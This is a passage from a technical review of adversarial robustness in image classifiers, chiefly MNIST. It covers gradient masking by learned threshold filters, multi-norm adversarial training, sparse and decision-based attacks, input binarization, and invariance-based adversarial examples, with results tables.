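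An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 example after an L∞ attack or a −1 example after an L1 attack. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore average exactly 50%, no better than random guessing.

A threshold filter resembles the classifier that relies on the strong feature, since it responds to large values of single pixels, while a filter that adds up many pixels resembles the one that relies on the weak features. But MNIST is easier than the artificial task. Some networks kept about half their accuracy against attacks in all three distances, which would be impossible if the theorem applied to real digits.

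### Madry and colleagues revise their claim

Madry and colleagues revised their paper in September 2019. They still report that L2 PGD fails at a budget of 4.5, but no longer treat this as evidence of robustness. They write that changes of that size would alter which digit the image shows, so the network is unlikely to be that robust. They suggest that the threshold filters may mask the gradient, and they add results from the Boundary Attack, under which the network is much more fragile than under PGD.

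They maintain that the network resists L2 attacks better than an undefended one. Tramèr and Boneh describe its robustness in other distances as no better than an undefended model's, or even worse. Much of this difference may come from the size of the attack budget. At L2 = 1.5, Schott and colleagues found that the network scored 35%, against 8% for an undefended one. At L2 = 2, Tramèr and Boneh's own L∞-trained network scored 11.3%, against 8.5%. The L2 advantage is probably real, but it has almost disappeared by a budget of 2.

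### Does the number of threshold filters matter?

If thresholds cause the masking, a network with fewer of them might show less of it. Maini, Wong and Kolter examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, using multi steepest descent, a new way of training against several distances.

The older methods run a separate PGD attack for each distance and compare the results at the end. Multi steepest descent builds a single attack and compares the distances at every step. Starting from the current change δ, it computes one candidate for each distance p:

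$$\delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big), \qquad p \in \{\infty, 2, 1\}$$

Here v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest when length is measured by distance p, and Π_p brings the result back within the budget for p. The attack keeps the candidate with the highest loss and repeats from there. A single attack can therefore mix steps that change many pixels with steps that change only a few.

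With budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, this training gave 58.4% accuracy against all attacks combined. Maini and colleagues' own versions of worst-case and average training reached 42.1% and 34.9%. In L1, the new network scored 70.4% under PGD and 70.7% under the Pointwise Attack, so there was no sign of masking. The average-trained network scored 66.5% under PGD and 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack.

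Masking was also the main reason the older methods were hard to tune. When Maini and colleagues searched over training settings, nearly all the networks stayed above 50% accuracy against gradient attacks alone. Adding the Pointwise Attack caused most of the losses. Worst-case training exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

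The first-layer filters partly fit the threshold explanation. Unlike the L∞-trained network, the networks trained against L1 or L2 alone had no threshold filters. With multi steepest descent, changing the size of the L∞ steps during training could reduce the number of threshold filters, and networks with fewer did better against decision-based attacks. Under the older methods, the same adjustment barely changed the filters, but cruder changes, such as stopping training early or enlarging the L1 budget, reduced both the number of threshold filters and the vulnerability to decision-based attacks.

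But Maini and colleagues warn that the number of threshold filters has no consistent relation to either performance or masking. Some networks with more of these filters resisted decision-based attacks better than networks with fewer.

This weakens a simple version of the account, in which each extra threshold filter adds some masking, but it is compatible with the mechanism. The gradient depends on whether a black pixel has another strong route into the network. Three threshold filters can therefore block the signal if the other 29 filters are close to zero, and the signal might survive even with twenty threshold filters if the remaining twelve are ordinary.

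The comparison is also indirect, because changing the step size affects the whole network, not only its first layer. A cleaner test would keep the weights fixed and, only when computing the attack's gradient, give the filters a small positive slope below their thresholds. If the thresholds are responsible, L2 PGD should then find many of the adversarial examples it now misses.

### Newer attacks

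A common check for gradient masking is to attack the target network with adversarial examples built on another network. If these do more damage than a direct attack, the target's gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports this comparison for an adversarially trained MNIST network under a small L2 budget. Accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% with examples from a second adversarially trained network and 98.47% with examples from an undefended one. The direct attack did the most damage, as expected when the gradients are useful.

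However, the robust MNIST network would have passed the same check. In Schott and colleagues' L2 tests, transferred examples were less effective against it than PGD, but the Boundary Attack was far more effective than either. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that a network's gradients are sound.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score on a standard benchmark may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. They also note that available benchmarks do not cover changes to a few pixels. They propose combining attacks that succeed on different images and keeping the smallest change found for each image. They tested this on colour photographs, not on MNIST.

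In L2, better gradient attacks have helped only a little. Maini and colleagues tried DDN, a 2018 attack that adjusts the direction and size of the change to the image separately. At L2 = 2, it left their L∞-trained network with 63.9% accuracy, compared with 68.8% under their L2 PGD and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack.

In L0, a gradient attack has come much closer to matching attacks without gradients. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed pixels, which has no useful slope, with a smooth approximation:

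$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A pixel that changes by 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, and one that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. At each step, σ-zero rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, updates the image, and undoes any pixel change smaller than a cut-off. The cut-off starts at 0.3, rises when the image fools the network, and falls otherwise.

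The initial step size is 1, so the first step can take a pixel from black to white. The attack may work against thresholds because it can jump over the flat region where L2 PGD makes slow progress. It still needs some gradient to choose the pixel, and weak filters like those in the robust MNIST network could provide it.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on two MNIST networks, one trained on DDN examples and the other with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The table gives the share of test images on which each attack fooled the network by changing at most 24 pixels. Sparse-RS, the random search that had weakened the published results for ABS, is the only listed attack that doesn't use gradients.

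| Attack | DDN-trained network | TRADES-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD in L0 | 74.0% | 61.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | 82.8% | 62.3% |
| σ-zero | 83.7% | 98.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 79.5% | 98.9% |

On the TRADES network, random search beat three of the four gradient attacks by more than 30 percentage points, the pattern masking would produce. Only σ-zero performed comparably to random search. In a separate comparison of the smallest successful changes, σ-zero needed a median of 9 pixels on this network, while the best of the other gradient attacks needed 18. On the DDN network the medians were much closer, at 16 and 18.

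The TRADES network appeared more robust than the DDN network under VFGA, a gradient attack, with medians of 57 and 27 pixels, but less robust under σ-zero, with medians of 9 and 16. Cinà and colleagues did not examine either network's first-layer filters, so thresholds are a plausible but unproven cause of this pattern.

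## 2018 to 2026: thresholding by hand, and thresholding beyond MNIST

If the threshold filters explain why Madry et al.'s MNIST network is robust, a designer should be able to build them in and skip adversarial training. Three groups tried this on MNIST, and their networks had accuracies of 0%, 64% and 91.2% under attack.

### Three attempts with different results

Madry and colleagues tried to build in by hand the threshold filters, sparse second layer and uneven output biases they had found in the robust network. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Their appendix gives neither the cut-offs nor the attack's budget.

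Schott and colleagues trained a binarized network only on clean digits, setting every pixel to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5 in both training and testing. It labelled 98.5% of clean test digits correctly and 64% at ε = 0.3. In the same tests at ε = 0.3, the robust MNIST network scored 88%, and an undefended network with the binarized network's architecture scored 0%.

In *Binary thresholding defense against adversarial attacks* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the internal outputs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks and concluded that thresholding was the key difference. They then thresholded the input image directly. On MNIST they report 99.0% accuracy on clean images and 91.2% under a PGD attack with full access to the model, slightly better than adversarial training.

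These figures are hard to compare because PGD needs a gradient to follow, and the slope of a hard threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump.

Attackers get around this by running the image through the real threshold and pretending, only when they compute the gradient, that the threshold was something smoother. Schott and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a smooth curve instead. For two brightness levels, their formula simplifies to

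$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a(x-0.5)}}, \qquad a = 10 \text{ on MNIST}$$

The slope of this curve is 5 at the cut-off, 3.9 at a brightness of 0.45 and only 0.0009 at 0. For L∞ PGD, it matters whether the attack uses a substitute, but which of the two methods it uses shouldn't matter. Both slopes are positive, and the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so both methods move each pixel in the same direction.

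Schott and colleagues also estimated gradients numerically and tried examples made for another network. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation to the network.

| L∞ attack | Binarized network | Robust MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred examples | 85% | 92% |
| FGSM | 77% | 93% |
| PGD | 70% | 90% |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 70% | 89% |
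| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 67% | 90% |
| Smallest change from any attack | 64% | 88% |

The choice of attack changed the binarized network's score by 21 percentage points, but the robust network's by only 5. A single figure for a hard-threshold defence, such as the 91.2% that Wang and colleagues report, therefore means little unless we know how the gradients for PGD were computed. The 64% figure is more reliable because it combines several kinds of attack.

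Thresholding does provide some real robustness. Binarizing the input made Schott and colleagues' ABS model much more robust in L∞ without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues computed certificates for discretized MNIST images. A certificate is a condition that, when an image meets it, proves that no attack within the budget can change the label. Thresholding on MNIST therefore does not merely hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks.

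### What a cut-off leaves open

The hand-built networks may have done worse than the binarized one because their thresholds were soft. If an attacker dims a white pixel by 0.3, binarization at 0.5 still gives 1, but the output of a threshold filter drops. PGD can find such changes easily because the ReLU has a nonzero slope at bright pixels. The robust network's later layers would have learned to tolerate dimmed strokes during adversarial training, but those of the hand-built networks were trained on clean digits, which does not require this tolerance.

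Binarization is vulnerable at the grey edges of strokes. A pixel of 0.45 normally becomes 0, but if an attacker raises it by 0.3 to 0.75, it becomes 1. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can flip any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8. Black and white pixels don't flip because they can only reach 0.3 and 0.7, which doesn't cross the threshold of 0.5.

Few pixels are that grey. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues' 2017 limit of 6% amounts to about 47 of an image's 784 pixels. But the binarized network failed on half the test digits when an attacker could choose 11 pixels to change, so 47 may be more than enough to fool it, even if they all lie along the edges of strokes. Adversarial training could make a network more robust to unreliable edges, which might explain part of the gap between 64% and 88%. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

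The accuracy gap between the two networks also depends on the perturbation budget. At 0.3, the budget the robust network was trained for, its accuracy is 88% and the binarized network's is 64%. At 0.34, the median L∞ distance for both networks, both are at 50%. Schott and colleagues' preprint states that the robust network "performs not much better than simple input binarization", which fits the medians but not the 24-point difference at 0.3.

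### Why thresholding saves training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offer a theoretical reason why thresholds suit MNIST. Their team included Madry. They studied an artificial task, the Bernoulli model, in which every pixel is either −1 or +1. Each of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, has an ideal pattern, and the two patterns are exact opposites. If θ is the pattern for +1, then an image x from class y has

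$$x_i = \begin{cases} y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau\\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau\end{cases}$$

A small τ makes each pixel barely informative, but an image with many pixels is still easy to classify. For example, with d = 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.1, each pixel matches its class's pattern 60% of the time. A linear classifier can use a single training image, multiplied by its label, as its weights w, and predict the sign of the weighted sum of a new image's pixels. For a new image of class +1, that sum averages 4τ²d = 400, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is almost always right.

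An L∞ attacker can shift every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon d = 10{,}000\,\varepsilon$$

so a change of only 0.04 per pixel cancels the average margin of 400. If the classifier knew the true pattern θ, the margin would be 2τd = 2,000 and the attacker would need 0.2. More training images bring the weights closer to θ by averaging out the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of images any linear classifier needs for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²d/log d, when τ shrinks with d as d^(−1/4) and ε is less than 3τ.

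Thresholding at zero removes this extra need. Any change smaller than 1 leaves a pixel of +1 positive and a pixel of −1 negative, so the threshold restores the original image exactly. The classifier built from one training image then works as well under attack as on clean images. On MNIST's scale from 0 to 1, the corresponding limit is 0.5.

The lower bound covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't show that a neural network must learn thresholds. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed normally distributed pixels, which have no gap where a cut-off could go. They proved that in this case, at a fixed ε, every learning method, linear or not, needs roughly √d times as many samples for robust classification as for standard classification.

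They then tested the idea on MNIST by replacing a small network's first convolutional layer with two fixed channels:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\varepsilon))$$

At ε = 0.3, the cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.7, the same values the robust network learned. For networks trained on clean images, Schmidt and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9. They trained on random subsets of the data and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The fixed channels greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a given robust accuracy. Against attacks with ε = 0.1, the channels gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness with no other change to the architecture or training.

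The original architecture could have learned these filters, so the fixed channels added no capacity. With the filters built in, the network no longer needed data to learn them.

This success need not contradict Madry and colleagues' failure. With a cut-off of 0.1, dimming a white pixel by 0.1 reduces the channel's output from 0.9 to 0.8, a drop of 11%, compared with 43% when the cut-off and the budget are both 0.3. Soft thresholds may therefore be enough at small budgets, while at larger budgets the later layers may also need to handle weakened strokes. Training networks with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on clean digits and attacking them with a range of budgets would test this directly.

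### When ignoring small changes is a mistake

A threshold discards every change that doesn't cross it, including changes that matter to people. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a 1 and an altered copy that people read as a 4. After binarization at 0.5 the two images are identical, so no classifier that receives the binarized image can tell them apart. An attacker can make such a copy by drawing the extra strokes at a brightness of 0.49, which is easy to see on black but becomes 0 after binarization.

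Such an image is called an invariance-based adversarial example because the model's prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for these examples within the limits on pixel changes that researchers use to measure robustness. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then changed the test digit to resemble that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

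Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who labelled the image agreed on the same new digit. Of 100 unaltered digits, 98 got the same label from everyone who saw them. The altered images gave these results:

| Change | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
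| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated L0 attack changed a median of 25 pixels when it succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often different models gave the new label on the images that the automated L∞ attacks had successfully altered:

| Model | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 33% | 51% |
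| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

The models with the most L∞ robustness agreed with people least often. But the ε = 0.3 column covers only 21 images, so 33% is about seven of them, and in the 2019 version of the experiment the undefended network also scored 0%. Tramèr and colleagues found better evidence of a trend in a separate test, where they trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often.

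The human study also suggests that the robust network, which scores 88%, sometimes keeps the original label on images that people would see as a different digit. If an attacker can turn about a fifth of the digits into different digits within ε = 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on those images. The standard test would count each change as a failure, so that classifier's robust accuracy would be around 79%.

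Certified models have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 model with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at ε = 0.4, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, they matched people's labels 12% of the time, about chance level. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, even when the change makes people see a different digit.

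Tramèr and colleagues did not examine the models' filters, so these results concern L∞ robustness in general. The results also suggest why training allows such excessive stability. MNIST's digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the ambiguous images rarely occur in the data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8. Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect this count, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding random rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network.

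### Learned thresholds in colour-image models

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, looked for similar filters in 71 publicly available robust models. The models used 13 architectures and classified colour photographs from the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper compared them with models that had the same architectures but no robust training. They analysed only 3 × 3 filters, which excluded the first layers of the ImageNet models.

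The first layer differed sharply between the two groups. The ordinary models had a varied set of filters, while almost all the robust ones had many filters that only computed a weighted sum of a single pixel's colour values. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, followed by a ReLU, act as thresholds. If the weights are w, the pixel's colours are x and the cut-off is t, the output stays at zero under every permitted change when

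$$w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \le t$$

This extends the condition for the MNIST filters to three colours. The budgets are much smaller, at 8/255 ≈ 0.03 for CIFAR images, but colour values vary continuously, so some pixels will almost always be close enough to the cut-off for an attacker to push them across it.

The evidence for thresholding here is weaker than on MNIST. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the outputs of randomly chosen filters from one network for a clean and an attacked photograph of a cat, and the differences between the two sets of outputs vanished in some regions, such as the cat or the background. They present thresholding as a hypothesis and did not remove or alter the filters to see how much robustness depended on them. Any benefit is also limited, because the robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 56.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 86.9% on clean images.

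### Built-in thresholds on richer data

Attempts to build thresholds into colour-image models have had little success. Schmidt and colleagues tried their fixed channels on CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference. Wang and colleagues' defence did worse than adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

Chen and colleagues studied pixel discretization, which replaces each pixel with the nearest value in a fixed set. Binarization is the case with two values. They explain that discretization works if the pixels form well-separated clusters, as they do on MNIST, because a small change then can't move a pixel from one cluster to another. The pixels in colour photographs don't form such clusters. Using few values destroys detail that the classifier needs, and using many puts the cut-offs so close together that small changes cross them.

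With eight evenly spaced values, for example, neighboring values are 1/7 ≈ 0.14 apart, with seven cut-offs between them. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 44% of them across a cut-off. Discretization would remove the attacker's changes to the rest, but each crossing would change the value that reaches the classifier by 0.14, more than four times the change the attacker made.

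Chen and colleagues also chose the values to fit the pixels in each dataset, but this didn't solve the problem. They conclude that discretization is unlikely to help a fragile classifier unless the data are very simple. Even Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format as MNIST, gave poorer results at a budget of only 0.1.

Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, studied built-in thresholds in a different kind of classifier. A weightless network has no numerical weights to train. It converts its input to bits, stores the bit patterns of the training examples in memory tables, and picks the class whose tables recognize the most patterns in a new input. To produce the bits, it compares each pixel with b thresholds. A change to the image can therefore affect the prediction only by crossing a threshold, and the number of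 bits that can change is at most

$$H_\varepsilon(x) = \text{the number of thresholds within } \varepsilon \text{ of their pixel's value}$$

If this number is zero, no permitted change can affect the prediction. More thresholds generally mean more opportunities for an attacker. Coutinho and colleagues varied b on MNIST and kept the rest of the network fixed. They then ran a random search that pushed pixels just across their nearest thresholds, with an L2 budget of 3:

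| Thresholds per pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 90.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%, so the extra thresholds brought almost no benefit. The trend is consistent with how many black pixels an attack can raise to the lowest threshold. With one threshold at 0.5, a budget of 3 can raise 36 pixels to it, since √(36 × 0.5²) = 3. With six thresholds, the lowest is at 1/7, and the same budget can raise 441. But even with a single threshold, the network was vulnerable to most of these attacks.

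The position of the thresholds also mattered. One version of the network places them where each pixel's training values are most common. When Coutinho and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1, this version's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 10.1%. A version with evenly spaced thresholds and otherwise the same settings stayed at about 94%. They suggest placing thresholds away from the training data as a defence, but have not yet tested this. Adversarial training had put the robust MNIST network's thresholds away from the data too, between the values of the black and white pixels.
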